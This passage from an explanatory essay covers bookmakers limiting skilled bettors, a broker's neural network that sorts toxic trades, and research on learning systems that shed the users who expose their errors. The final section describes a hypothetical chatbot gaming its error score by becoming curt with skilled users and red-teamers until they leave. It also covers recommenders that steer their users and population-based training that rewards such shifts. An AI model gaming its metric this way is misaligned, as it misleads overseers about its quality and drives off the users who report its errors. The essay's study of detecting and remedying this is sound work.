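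Journalists documented this treatment in the autumn of 2026. Pearson and Alcantara (2026), in *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, described how Pearson copied the betting patterns of a problem gambler and lost $10,000. After one week, DraftKings emailed him an invitation to become a VIP, the day after he had lost $1,800 on basketball in a single night. The following month, CBS News reported on such perks and on the limits that companies put on winners.

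Some skilled bettors take advantage of this by pretending to be bad at betting. *Why Professional Gamblers Act like Addicts*, from the newsletter howgamblingworks, describes how its writer had three accounts limited in a week and learned from a friend about "priming", which means placing foolish bets so that the bookmaker will think the customer is a losing bettor. Pearson's experience suggests that the disguise could work, though it is only one case and his losses were real. Priming also makes the bookmaker's records less reliable, because some of the bad bets in them are deliberate.

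### Whether AI sets the limits

Tupikova's *NYT* (2026) summarised a New York Times investigation into a 2023 DraftKings model that estimated each online casino player's losses per promotion. The company directed its bonuses towards the players with the highest estimates. This makes it more plausible that a bookmaker would build a similar model to limit bettors, though it is not evidence about how DraftKings limits its sports bettors.

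In April 2025, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked each operator whether it used artificial intelligence "or a similar type of technology" to raise or lower stake factors. No answer appears to be public. The commission promised to keep the replies confidential, and Torrisi's report includes none of them. The commission's *Meeting Materials* (2025) show that it also planned to hold a November discussion of operators' use of technology in private.

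The commission returned to the subject after the New York Times investigation. It told its staff to question DraftKings and to survey how every licensed operator uses AI, according to Tupikova's *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* (2026). ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026) reported in October that Massachusetts was investigating, regulators in Maine were watching, and DraftKings denied wrongdoing.

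Most of what is publicly known comes from former insiders such as Fargis, who told Funt in 2022 that large operators have to automate some decisions about limits. That automation could be a simple rule written by people, such as one that cuts the limit of anyone who beats the closing line by 5 per cent over 20 bets. There is no public evidence that a bookmaker's system has learned to limit skilled bettors without anyone instructing it to.

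### What Britain found

In Britain, a much larger market, the Gambling Commission asked large online bookmakers in early 2025 for data on almost 15 million active accounts, covering all of 2024. The law firm Wiggin analysed the results in *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*. Bookmakers had restricted 643,779 accounts for commercial reasons, or 4.31 per cent of the total. They had lowered the stake factor on 62 per cent of the restricted accounts and closed 52 per cent. These groups overlap because bookmakers often lower a customer's stake factor before closing the account.

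The lowered stake factors were usually severe. SBC News' *UKGC seeks fair spotlight on commercial restrictions* reported that 22 per cent of affected customers could bet less than 1 per cent of the normal maximum, and another 36 per cent could bet between 1 and 9 per cent.

Of the restricted accounts, 46.78 per cent were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.42 per cent of all active accounts. The second figure includes the restricted accounts, as both Wiggin and Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* describe it. Leaving them out lowers it only slightly, to about 24.5 per cent. These percentages imply the following approximate numbers of accounts:

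| | In profit | Not in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 301,000 | 343,000 |
| Not restricted | 3.5 million | 10.8 million |

Bookmakers had restricted about 8 per cent of the accounts that were in profit and about 3 per cent of the others. Winning customers were more likely to face restrictions, but more than half of the restricted accounts were not in profit.

Bookmakers may often restrict the wrong people, but these figures don't establish that. If bookmakers identified skilled bettors perfectly and restricted each one after 50 bets like those at the start of this section, 39 per cent of the restricted accounts would still be behind. The share can be higher for people who bet on outsiders. Someone who takes odds of 10-1 on horses with a one-in-ten chance of winning makes an average of 10 cents per dollar bet, but has a 55 per cent chance of being behind after 15 bets. The British data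 would need to include closing line value to separate unlucky experts from ordinary customers whom bookmakers had misjudged.

Regulators worry about the second group. Jordan Maynard, the chair of the Massachusetts commission, told operators he was concerned about "the casual bettors that get caught up in the controls", according to Legal Sports Report. Neither regulator has published an estimate of how many such bettors there are.

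The British and Massachusetts restriction rates measure different things. The British rate is almost seven times as high, but it includes closed accounts. Counting only lowered stake factors, it is 2.68 per cent, about four times the Massachusetts rate. The British rate is also a share of active accounts, whereas Massachusetts asked operators how many customers had registered, which would include people who signed up and never came back.

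Keen bettors report far more restrictions than either regulator found. In a Racing Post survey of almost 10,000 people, about 32 per cent had faced restrictions on at least one account in the past year, up from about 26 per cent in 2023. People who answer a racing newspaper's survey are probably keener than the average customer, and many will have accounts with several bookmakers. Someone with ten accounts, each with an independent 4.31 per cent chance of restriction, would have a 36 per cent chance of having at least one restricted. In practice, restrictions are unlikely to be independent, since a bettor who looks skilled to one bookmaker will probably look skilled to others.

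### The operators' reasons

The executives at the September 2024 hearing denied limiting people for winning. CBS Sports reported that Kenneth Fuchs of Caesars said, "we are not banning customers for beating us", and that Jeremy Kolman of BetMGM said betting patterns mattered more than how much a customer made. The British figures support them in a narrow sense, since most customers in profit had no restrictions. But Massachusetts linked lower limits to beating the closing line, which matters to bookmakers because it predicts future wins. A company can therefore limit people before they win and truthfully say that it isn't limiting them for having won.

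Courtsiding gives bookmakers a better reason to limit customers, because more accurate forecasts would not stop it. But it would justify restricting only live bets, and the executives said they often responded by cutting a customer's limit for the rest of that contest. Most of the limits that regulators counted were broader or lasted longer. In Britain, only 5.72 per cent of restricted accounts had a limit on particular markets, and in Massachusetts most stake factors stayed the same for six months. Courtsiding can therefore explain only a small part of the total, unless companies react to it much more harshly than they said. Some might, since according to Fargis the software often can't limit a customer on just one type of bet.

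Commissioner O'Brien asked whether the companies could offer fewer live bets instead. The companies generally answered that they would earn less and the state would collect less tax. So they would rather keep offering bets they know they sometimes misprice, and limit the customers who exploit them.

Bookmakers elsewhere often cite arbitrage as a reason for restricting customers. An arbitrage bettor backs both sides of a match with different bookmakers whose odds differ. For example, if one bookmaker offers 2.15 on the home team and another offers 1.91 on the away team, a bettor who divides $100 correctly between them makes about $1.15 whoever wins. If the teams are in fact evenly matched, he gains an average of 7.5 cents per dollar at the first bookmaker and loses 4.5 at the second. Arbitrage could therefore account for some of the restricted customers who were not in profit, because a bettor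 can lose money at one bookmaker while profiting overall. But it is hardly a separate reason from skill, since the bettor profits from a bookmaker's wrong odds and the bookmaker could stop him by correcting them.

Another common complaint is bonus abuse, in which people sign up for free bets and special offers and do little other betting. A company can deal with this by withdrawing the offers from those customers, without lowering their maximum bet. Bonus abusers also don't need to beat the closing line, so their presence alone would not produce the correlation found in Massachusetts.

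Companies may also have to immediately stop a customer from betting to guard against match-fixing or money laundering. However, the British figures cover only commercial restrictions. According to Wiggin, they exclude those imposed to prevent money laundering, protect vulnerable gamblers or stop prohibited activity. Concerns about crime therefore can't explain the 643,779 restricted accounts, unless bookmakers misclassified some of them.

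The British regulator, quoted by SBC News, accepts a more general reason, which is that bookmakers may "manage liabilities". A bookmaker's liability is what it would have to pay out if a bet won. Managing liabilities is a good reason to cap the total it accepts on any outcome, but a $100 bet at 10-1 creates the same liability whether Andi Peters or his wife places it. Raising limits for losing customers, as bookmakers do in Massachusetts, even increases the possible payouts. Customers differ in how much the bookmaker expects to lose to them. Cory Fox of FanDuel came close to acknowledging this at the hearing when he said that the company wanted to avoid "unsustainable losses" and that some customers might have more information than it did.

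Fox also pointed out that only 0.043 per cent of bets are for the maximum amount the customer may place, which suggests that limits don't affect most betting. But the figure leaves out customers who stopped betting because their limits were too low.

Sarah Brennan of BetMGM made the best argument for limits, saying that they let bookmakers offer fair odds to everybody else. Neither regulator collected the data on odds and margins needed to check whether ordinary customers receive this benefit.

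### Bookmakers and exchanges that accept winners

Some bookmakers want skilled bettors as customers. Joe Brennan Jr. ran Prime Sports, a small bookmaker operating in New Jersey and Ohio at the time of the hearing. He told the commission that sharp bettors "are working for us, in a way", according to CBS Sports. He gave the example of the Patriot League, a minor college basketball competition that some bettors know better than any bookmaker. When one of them places a large early bet, Prime learns that its odds are too generous and changes them before other customers bet. Bond dealers seek out informed clients for the same reason.

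Larger bookmakers have less to gain from sharp bettors. Fox said that FanDuel might offer 37,000 different bets on 2,700 events at once. Correcting the odds on an obscure bet would earn it little, and for popular matches it can copy its rivals' odds. A new company with few forecasters has more to learn from its customers. This may explain why Prime's approach is unusual. However, Brennan's account is a bookmaker's description of its own business, and it includes no figures on how much the sharp bettors cost or earned the company.

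A betting exchange avoids the problem by letting customers bet against each other. One customer offers odds, another accepts them, and the exchange takes a commission. Suppose two people each put $100 on opposite sides of a match and the exchange keeps 2 per cent of the winner's gain. It earns $2 whoever wins, so it doesn't lose money to skilled bettors and wants them to bet more. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can work similarly. An AI company that charges a flat subscription resembles an exchange in that it doesn't directly lose money when a user finds an error.

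On an exchange, the customers who offer odds face the adverse selection instead of the bookmaker. They usually can't see who is accepting, so they have to protect themselves as Glosten and Milgrom's dealer does, by leaving a gap between the odds they offer on each side. If they lose too much, they may leave, and the exchange would then earn commission on fewer bets. An exchange therefore has some reason to worry about very skilled customers, but much less than a bookmaker does.

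Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the Massachusetts commission, recommended that the state allow exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers that accept sharp bettors. Dorson reported that Gouker also warned that if the state instead stopped ordinary bookmakers from limiting customers, they would probably offer fewer kinds of bets, worse odds and fewer promotions. France and Spain forbid stake limits on individual customers, according to SBC News, so comparing their odds with Britain's could test his prediction.

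Some skilled bettors go to illegal operators when no legal bookmaker or exchange will take their bets. The journalist David Hill told the Massachusetts hearing that offshore operators he had met in Costa Rica lost a lot of business when American states legalised betting, but that limits on winners were now sending some of those customers back. The British regulator has a similar concern, and it also suspects that restrictions encourage people to bet through several accounts, which makes crime harder to detect.

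## A learned model that sorts a currency broker's trades

Bookmakers keep confidential how they identify skilled customers, but researchers have published a method for a currency broker. In *Detecting toxic flow*, Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the chance that the price will move against the broker after each client trade. The broker keeps the trades that look safe and passes the rest on to an exchange. The network continues to learn as trades come in, but people chose what it learns to predict.

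### What makes a trade toxic

A client who buys euros from a broker pays the ask price and can sell them back only at the lower bid price, so he starts with a small loss. A trade is toxic if he could reverse it at a profit at some moment within a set time. Suppose he buys at $1.0502 when the bid is $1.0500. If the bid reaches $1.0503 eight seconds later, the trade is toxic over a ten-second window but may not be toxic over a five-second one.

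Cartea and colleagues had records of 462,023 euro-dollar trades, worth about €8.3 billion, that six clients made with LMAX Broker between 28 June and 21 October 2022. One client made two-thirds of them. The researchers checked each trade against prices on LMAX Exchange, where traders deal with each other anonymously. The table compares the share of trades that were toxic over different periods with the share a random walk would produce if it matched the ten-second figure.

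| Time allowed | Toxic trades | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 seconds | 25.5% | 21.6% |
| 10 seconds | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| 30 seconds | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| 70 seconds | 71.0% | 74.1% |

Cartea and colleagues use a random walk to explain why the share rises with time. Suppose the price moves up and down without any trend. The client starts behind by the spread, s, and the trade becomes toxic once the price has moved that far in his favour. For every path that reaches this point and ends above it, an equally likely mirror-image path reaches it and ends below. The chance of reaching it is therefore twice the chance of ending above it:

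share toxic = 2 × (1 − Φ(s / (σ√G))).

Here G is the time allowed in seconds, σ measures how much the price typically moves in one second, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. As G increases, the share approaches 100 per cent. A client who knows nothing about currencies can therefore make mostly toxic trades, if the broker waits long enough before judging them.

The random walk fits fairly well over the longer periods but produces far too few toxic trades at one second. Some clients may have been trading on price movements that had already started elsewhere. But spreads and volatility also change during the day, which would produce some extra toxic trades at short periods even if the clients had no skill.

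Toxic trades don't always cost the broker money. In the random walk, half of the trades that become toxic are no longer profitable for the client by the end of the time window. Cartea and colleagues point out that the broker would lose on every toxic trade only if it never hedged and every client closed the trade as soon as it became profitable.

### How the network learns

For each trade, the network receives 183 numbers. Of these, 168 describe recent activity. They consist of eight statistics, such as the spread and the number of trades the client has made, each measured over 21 recent periods. Seven of the periods are defined by elapsed seconds, seven by number of transactions and seven by volume traded. The other 15 numbers include the size of the order, the client's cash and holdings, and the share of his past trades that were toxic.

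The client's cash and holdings together show roughly how much he has won or lost with the broker that day. The share of his past trades that were toxic is more like closing line value, because it depends on where the price went after he traded, not on whether he took the profit.

The network has about 38,700 parameters. Cartea and colleagues trained it on the trades made up to the end of July, then fed it the later trades in order, as if they were arriving live. Updating every parameter after each trade would have needed far too much memory, so they devised a method called PULSE. It updates all 100 parameters in the network's last layer, but lets the earlier layers' parameters change only along the 20 main directions in which they moved during the original training. PULSE can therefore make an update and a new prediction in less than a millisecond.

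The size of an update depends on how wrong the prediction was. If the network gave a trade a 30 per cent chance of being toxic, the error is 0.7 if the trade was toxic and −0.3 if it was harmless. PULSE multiplies the error by the signals reaching the last layer and by the remaining uncertainty about each parameter, so parameters with less uncertainty change less. Updates are also delayed. When toxicity is measured over ten seconds, the broker has to wait the full ten seconds to be sure that a trade was harmless, and in the meantime the network classifies new trades using older parameters.

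### Keeping a trade or passing it on

If the predicted chance of toxicity is at or below a cutoff, the broker keeps the trade. It has sold euros to the client on its own account, so it loses money if the euro rises. If the prediction is above the cutoff, the broker buys the same amount of euros on the exchange, so later price movements don't affect it.

The best cutoff depends on how much the broker earns from a harmless trade and loses on a toxic one. In the test, the median toxic trade cost it 7 cents per thousand euros and the median harmless trade earned it 8 cents. If the averages equalled the medians, keeping a trade with toxicity p would earn 8(1 − p) − 7p cents, which is positive when p is below about 53 per cent.

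Cartea and colleagues tried ten cutoffs, from 5 to 95 per cent, and compared PULSE with three other methods: logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a running average of past toxicity. For every period they considered, the broker earned the most on the trades it kept when using PULSE. PULSE was also the best at choosing which trades to pass on, since those would have earned the least, or lost the most, if the broker had kept them. However, these results use the cutoff that turned out most profitable for each method. A real broker would have to choose one in advance and would probably earn less.

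The predictions were only moderately good. The preprint *Detecting Toxic Flow* (Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2023) reports how often each method ranked a randomly chosen toxic trade above a randomly chosen harmless one, a standard measure of predictive performance. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Over 30 seconds, PULSE scored 62.5 per cent, the random forest 56.8 and logistic regression 50. A small advantage can still be valuable to a broker that handles thousands of trades a day.

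The running average did little better than guessing. Cartea and colleagues included it because brokers commonly treat toxicity as a characteristic of the client, much as a bookmaker does when it gives a customer a stake factor. The six clients were too similar for that to help much. Over ten seconds, between 31 and 42 per cent of each client's trades were toxic. A separate average for each client did better than one average for everybody, but a broker that relied on labelling these clients would have missed most of what PULSE detected in the individual trades.

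### How much the client's identity helps

Cartea and colleagues found that the network predicted substantially worse without information about the client's cash, holdings and recent activity. For the client who traded most, predictive ability fell by close to 20 per cent, according to the preprint. In an earlier draft, they had found no advantage in using this information, so the result may depend on how they set up the test.

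They also trained a single network on 100 clients without any client-specific information. It did better than separate networks for the six largest clients, which did have that information. A broker with enough data might therefore protect itself reasonably well without tracking individuals, although the two setups differed in the number of clients as well as the information used.

### What a test on recorded trades leaves out

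Cartea and colleagues tested the system on recorded prices, not in live trading. In their test, the broker's actions do not affect prices, and passing a trade on costs nothing. Clients also keep sending the same trades, so the test cannot show whether any would have changed their behaviour or left. Every trade is set to €2,000, and the paper gives no measure of how much the profit figures might vary.

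Barzykin, Boyce and Neuman (2026), in *Unwinding Toxic Flow with Partial Information*, modelled some of these effects. In their model, a trading desk that passes orders on to the market moves the price against itself, and other traders react in ways that change the orders it receives next. In simulations, even weak reactions had a large effect on the desk's results, but the desk lost less than 0.1 per cent by having to infer how toxic its orders were instead of knowing. That comparison assumes the desk already has a good model of how toxicity behaves, but it suggests that an accurate test of a classifier's predictions can still miss much of what happens when a company acts on them.

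### Why passing a trade on differs from refusing it

When the broker passes a trade on, the client still gets all his euros at the quoted price and may never know. He gets the same service as before, so he hasn't been excluded, unlike a bettor whose limit has been cut.

The broker also keeps learning from the client, whereas a bookmaker that turns a bettor away no longer sees his bets. The broker can use exchange prices to find out whether a trade was toxic, even if it didn't keep the trade.

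But a company can pass a trade on cheaply only if its price is close to the market's. Cartea and colleagues assume that the broker offers the best prices on the exchange, so it can buy the euros for about what the client paid. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.91 on the home team when the best odds elsewhere are 1.74. If it accepts a $100 bet, it will owe $191 if the team wins. To cover that, it has to stake about $110 elsewhere, so it loses about $10 whatever the result. Passing trades on therefore protects a company from customers who know more than the whole market, but not from customers who have noticed that its price differs from the market's.

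A skilled user who finds an error in an AI model is usually more like the second kind of customer, since the fault lies in the company's own model. The company could still send her questions to a stronger model or a human expert instead of turning her away, but it would have to pay for this, like the bookmaker in the example.

### What a losing client's trades reveal

The broker's rule evaluates each trade by its expected profit or loss alone, leaving out the value of what the broker learns from the client. Cartea and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote about two clients whose trades they compared on 8 July 2022. More than half of client A's trades exposed the broker to a loss within half a second, while client B's typical trade was still unprofitable for the client after ten seconds. Other things being equal, the broker would prefer client B. But it could profit overall from trading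 with client A at a loss if it used those trades to guide its other investments.

*Brokers and Informed Traders* (Cartea and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2025), another paper by two of the three researchers, explores this possibility. Its model has a broker with one client who knows which way the price is heading and another who trades for unrelated reasons. The informed client buys faster when the upward trend is stronger, and more slowly when he already holds a lot. A broker that knows this pattern can work out the trend from his trades. For example, suppose he buys at a rate equal to 10 times the trend minus twice his holdings. If he holds 5 units and is buying at a rate of 20, the trend must be 3. The broker can then buy on the exchange for itself.

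In a million simulations, the broker lost money to the informed client on average, but recovered it from the other client and from its own trading on the exchange. Cartea and Sánchez-Betancourt call the losses "payment for toxic flow". The broker made $15 to $68 more per million dollars traded than with simpler strategies, such as immediately passing on all the informed client's trades.

A broker in this position has a reason to attract the informed client by offering better prices than the exchange, as Pinter and colleagues' bond dealers do. In one experiment, where the uninformed client traded more when prices were better, the broker did best by charging both clients about 65 per cent of the cost of trading on the exchange. *A Simple Strategy to Deal with Toxic Flow* (Cartea and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2025) later adapted the approach so that a broker could use it without estimating every number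 in the model separately.

Aqsha, Drissi and Sánchez-Betancourt (2024), in *Strategic Learning and Trading in Broker-Mediated Markets*, tested whether the broker could learn as much from market prices as from the client's trades. The benchmark was a broker that passed on the informed client's trades, kept the others and sold off its holdings at a steady rate. In simulations, a broker that inferred the price trend from the client's trades made $36 more per million dollars traded than this benchmark. A broker that used only market prices did no better than the benchmark, because random price movements hid the trend.

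The informed client does worse when the broker reads his trades this way. Aqsha and colleagues conclude that such clients need to hide their information or divide their trades among several brokers. Either would spoil the broker's estimate, which assumes that the broker sees all of the client's trades and that the client isn't trying to mislead it. A broker that keeps too much of the benefit from a skilled client's information can therefore lose access to that information, even if it never refuses him a trade.

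## How a learning system can drive away the users who expose its errors

Cartea and colleagues trained their network to predict toxic trades, and people decide what the broker does with the predictions. A learning system could also come to exclude skilled users without being trained to predict anything about them, because its measured error rate can fall either when it makes fewer errors or when the people who report the most errors stop using it.

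### Learning and steering

Suppose a company judges its chatbot by the share of sessions in which a user reports an error. Call this share L. If user i accounts for a share wᵢ of all sessions and reports an error in a share eᵢ of her own, then

L = Σ wᵢeᵢ,

where Σ means adding up over all users. When the company changes the chatbot, both the error rates and the shares can change. By a version of the product rule,

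change in L = Σ wᵢ Δeᵢ + Σ eᵢ Δwᵢ,

with the old shares in the first sum and the new error rates in the second. The first sum is negative if users report fewer errors. The second is negative if sessions shift away from users with high error rates, even if the chatbot's answers are no better.

Suppose the chatbot has 1,000 users with one session each per week. Of these, 980 are ordinary users who report an error in 1 per cent of sessions, and 20 are skilled users who report one in 40 per cent. The company receives 17.8 reports a week on average, so L is 1.78 per cent. If the 20 skilled users leave, L falls to 1.0 per cent. The measured error rate has fallen by 44 per cent, although the model has not changed.

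*Performative Prediction* (2023) calls the first way of improving a score learning and the second steering. According to *Performative Power* (2022), a firm with enough influence over its users can steer them towards more predictable behaviour. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) applied the same decomposition to language models and showed that a model's effect on what users request can make the worse of two models look better. In her example, two models draft emails. Both succeed at 90 per cent of routine requests, but the new model succeeds at 70 per cent of difficult ones and the old model at 30 per cent. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, and users who receive an excellent draft go on to ask for something difficult. In the second round, the new model therefore gets mostly difficult requests and succeeds 72 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for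 the old one.

In Li's example, a tenth of users leave after an unusable first draft. That share is the same for both models, so the gap in the second round comes from what the remaining users ask for. Her analysis also applies when departures change the mix of users. She shows that a live test must agree with a test on identical prompts if the difference on identical prompts is large enough. The threshold is the share of use that shifts multiplied by the gap between the new model's best and worst results on different kinds of prompt. In the chatbot example, 2 per cent of use shifts and the gap is 39 percentage points, so the threshold is 0.78 points. A smaller improvement can look worse in a live test than a version that merely drives people away. For example, a version that corrected a quarter of everyone's errors and kept all 1,000 users would score 1.34 per cent, and a company that compared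 live scores would prefer the version that corrected nothing and lost the 20 skilled users.

### Four conditions for learned exclusion

A system can learn to exclude skilled users only if the company scores it on the users who remain and its behaviour affects who remains. The system must also be able to observe something that predicts which users are skilled, and training or selection must credit behaviour for its later effects.

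Driving users away may not improve the score if it also covers people who have left. If the company counted each departed user's missing session as a failure, losing the 20 skilled users would raise L from 1.78 to 2.98 per cent. Counting satisfied sessions would also penalise their loss, because they have 12 of those a week in total. Counting complaints would still reward it, because the weekly total would fall from 17.8 to 9.8.

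A system can't drive users away if its behaviour has no effect on who stays, as when employees have to use their company's chatbot. But those employees can stop reporting errors, and a score based on reports would then improve just as if they had left.

Without any signal of skill, the system could only drive people away at random, which would leave the average roughly unchanged. But the signal can be very crude. Suppose that 100 users write long follow-up questions, including all 20 skilled users, and that the chatbot drives all 100 away. The error rate still falls to 1.0 per cent, and that figure doesn't reflect the loss of 80 ordinary users. The system may not need to tell users apart if it behaves in a way that bothers skilled users most. A chatbot that stopped giving anyone sources would probably lose more of the users who check them than of those who don't.

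Annoying a skilled user usually makes the score worse at first. Suppose the chatbot becomes curt with the 20 skilled users, who report errors in 60 per cent of their sessions that week and then leave. L rises to 2.18 per cent in the first week and falls to 1.0 per cent in the second. A training method that counts only the current week would discourage the curtness, while one that counts the second week would encourage it.

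### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

The most direct experiments on this question date from 2020. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied systems that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. They introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a system's own behaviour causes in its inputs or users. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions.

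Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the score. They call it revealed if the learning method would tend to find that behaviour, given enough training and a large enough model, and hidden otherwise. A system might still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because it has too little data. In their example of a news recommender that tries to predict clicks, an incentive to drive users away is present whenever some kinds of user are easier to predict than others. It stays hidden if the training method never accounts for how today's recommendations affect tomorrow's users.

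This means a company can change what its system learns without changing the score. Krueger and colleagues tested this with population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A company does something similar when it tries several versions of a chatbot on different groups of users and keeps the best.

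### Two tests of a training method

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so it should predict zero for both. But if its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. (The paper's introduction swaps the two numbers, but its formal definition and results use this version.) If each number normally has a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average total squared error of 2. A learner that always predicts zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has an error of about 1.25. Its predictions of the second number are slightly worse, but the first number becomes easy to predict, much as the curt chatbot does worse for a week but then has easier users.

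Ordinary gradient descent passed this test. It adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the error just made, without accounting for any effect on the next step, so the second prediction settles near zero. Population-based training often failed because it compares learners by their error at the end of an interval. By then, a learner whose second prediction has drifted above 0.5 has a lower error than the others, so the method copies it.

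The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward at each step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it shows that later effects have influenced what the learner does.

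Without population-based training, the standard learner almost never failed. With it, failures were common in large populations, especially when the method copied learners frequently. Some failures occurred even when it copied learners after every step and judged them on that step alone. This can happen because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its reward tends to be higher. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate. If one starts defecting, it earns half a point and the method copies it. At the next step, the defector loses half a point because it defected on the previous step, while the remaining cooperators still earn zero.

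The researchers tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with a method that maximised total reward over several steps, learners failed only when the method considered more than one step, which supports the explanation based on looking further ahead. They also tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. Even when set to ignore future rewards, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average zero and cooperating −1/2. But a learner that usually repeats its previous move mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, which makes cooperation look better than it is. These failures needed specially chosen starting conditions, so they show that the problem can occur but don't establish that it is common.

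The Q-learning result suggests how a company could accidentally reward its chatbot for excluding users. Suppose the company compares accounts where the chatbot has been curt with accounts where it has been patient, and finds fewer complaints per session in the curt group. The people who complain may have already left that group. If so, training the chatbot to imitate the curt conversations would reward it for driving those people away, which affects later sessions, even though the company only looked at current ones.

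### The simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the program picks a user, the recommender chooses an article to show at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they dislike it. Seeing an article also increases their interest in its subject. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Some runs used population-based training, which copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps.

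Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The simulation produces some shift of this kind under any training method, so the shift alone doesn't show that a recommender learned to drive people away. Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy gives better evidence. Above 60 per cent accuracy, those with population-based training had changed their user base more than those without it, and below 60 per cent they had changed it less. This suggests that only a fairly capable system can exploit the incentive.

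The simulation is crude, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. The effect depended on the mix of users changing faster than each user's interests, and the users who disappeared had no special ability to find errors.

The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives something up to make its environment easier, the next learner benefits instead. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

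In the recommender, the method did not noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the copies of the news service develop different audiences, so a recommender that suits one may not suit another. A company could try something similar by reassigning users to different versions of its chatbot every day. If one version drove a skilled user away, every version would stop receiving her complaints, so none would gain an advantage over the others. But managers who compared this month's score with last month's would still see an improvement after she left.

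### Departures that nobody selected for

Skilled users may also leave simply because the system keeps making errors. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, modelled this with the equation

N(t + 1) = πN(t) + β.

N is the number of users in a group, π is the share who stay from one period to the next, and β is the number who join each period. If π and β are constant, N settles at β/(1 − π).

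Suppose 98 ordinary and 2 skilled users start using the chatbot each week, and anyone who finds an error leaves. With the error rates used earlier, the service will eventually have 9,800 ordinary users but only 5 skilled ones. The skilled users are 2 per cent of new users but about 0.05 per cent of the user base, and L is 1.02 per cent. The company gets almost all the improvement it would get by excluding the skilled users, without any training.

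Training can then make the imbalance worse. Zhang and colleagues considered a system that minimises its average error over current users, and so gives less weight to a group as it shrinks. If this makes the group's members more likely to leave, its share of users keeps falling and may approach zero. In their example, a speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers. As those speakers leave, it has less data from them and becomes less accurate for those who remain. Common fairness rules may not help. For example, equalising approval rates between groups can speed up the decline if people are leaving because of errors.

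Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, modelled a recommender with mainstream and niche users and found that niche users leave when the mainstream share of the population is above a threshold. In one simulation, where the threshold was 35 per cent, all the niche users eventually left when the mainstream share was 50 per cent, but both groups stayed when it was 25 per cent. The threshold can also change during a simulation. In another run, both groups were becoming more active until the threshold fell from 53 to 49 per cent, just below the mainstream share of 50 per cent. The niche users then began to leave, so early growth doesn't guarantee that a group will stay.

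Shashidhar and colleagues also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Nearly half the users who preferred niche music went 30 days without using the service, compared with a quarter of those who preferred popular music. This fits the model, but niche listeners may have had other reasons to leave. The researchers found that equalising error rates between the two groups reduced the problem.

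These models fit some skilled users better than others. An accountant who wants correct answers about tax may well leave a chatbot that keeps getting them wrong. But a red-teamer, who tests chatbots for a living, expects errors and may stay longer if she finds many. Red-teamers are therefore more likely to leave because of how the system or the company treats them than because of the errors themselves.

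Skilled users may also move to a competitor. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models several services whose users move towards whichever makes fewer errors for them. In every stable outcome of the model, each group of users ended up with a single service. Having more services led to better results overall, because a group that one service handles badly can find another that specialises in it. The company that skilled users leave still loses their error reports, but a competitor may gain them.

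When users leave, a company's records may not show whether training encouraged their departure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. A stable model has the lowest error on the users it ends up with. An optimal model has the lowest error after accounting for how each model changes its users, so its error is never higher than a stable model's. A company that only retrains on its current users is looking for a stable model and may lose skilled users in the process, while one that searches for the best score after deployment is looking for an optimal model and may find that losing those users produces the best score.

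An investigator could try to find out why critical users left by retraining the system with departed users counted as failures. If the system then treated critical users better, the old score had probably encouraged it to treat them badly. If its behavior toward them didn't change, they had probably been leaving for other reasons.

### When looking ahead keeps users

Giving a system credit for later effects can also protect users, depending on what its score rewards. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2023) simulated users who usually leave after a wrong prediction. A system that minimised its current error lost most of the minority group. Another system, which planned ahead to keep as many people as possible in each group, accepted a small bias in the minority's favour and kept the minority users. Krueger and colleagues' recommenders also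 benefited from later effects, but they competed on accuracy among the remaining users.

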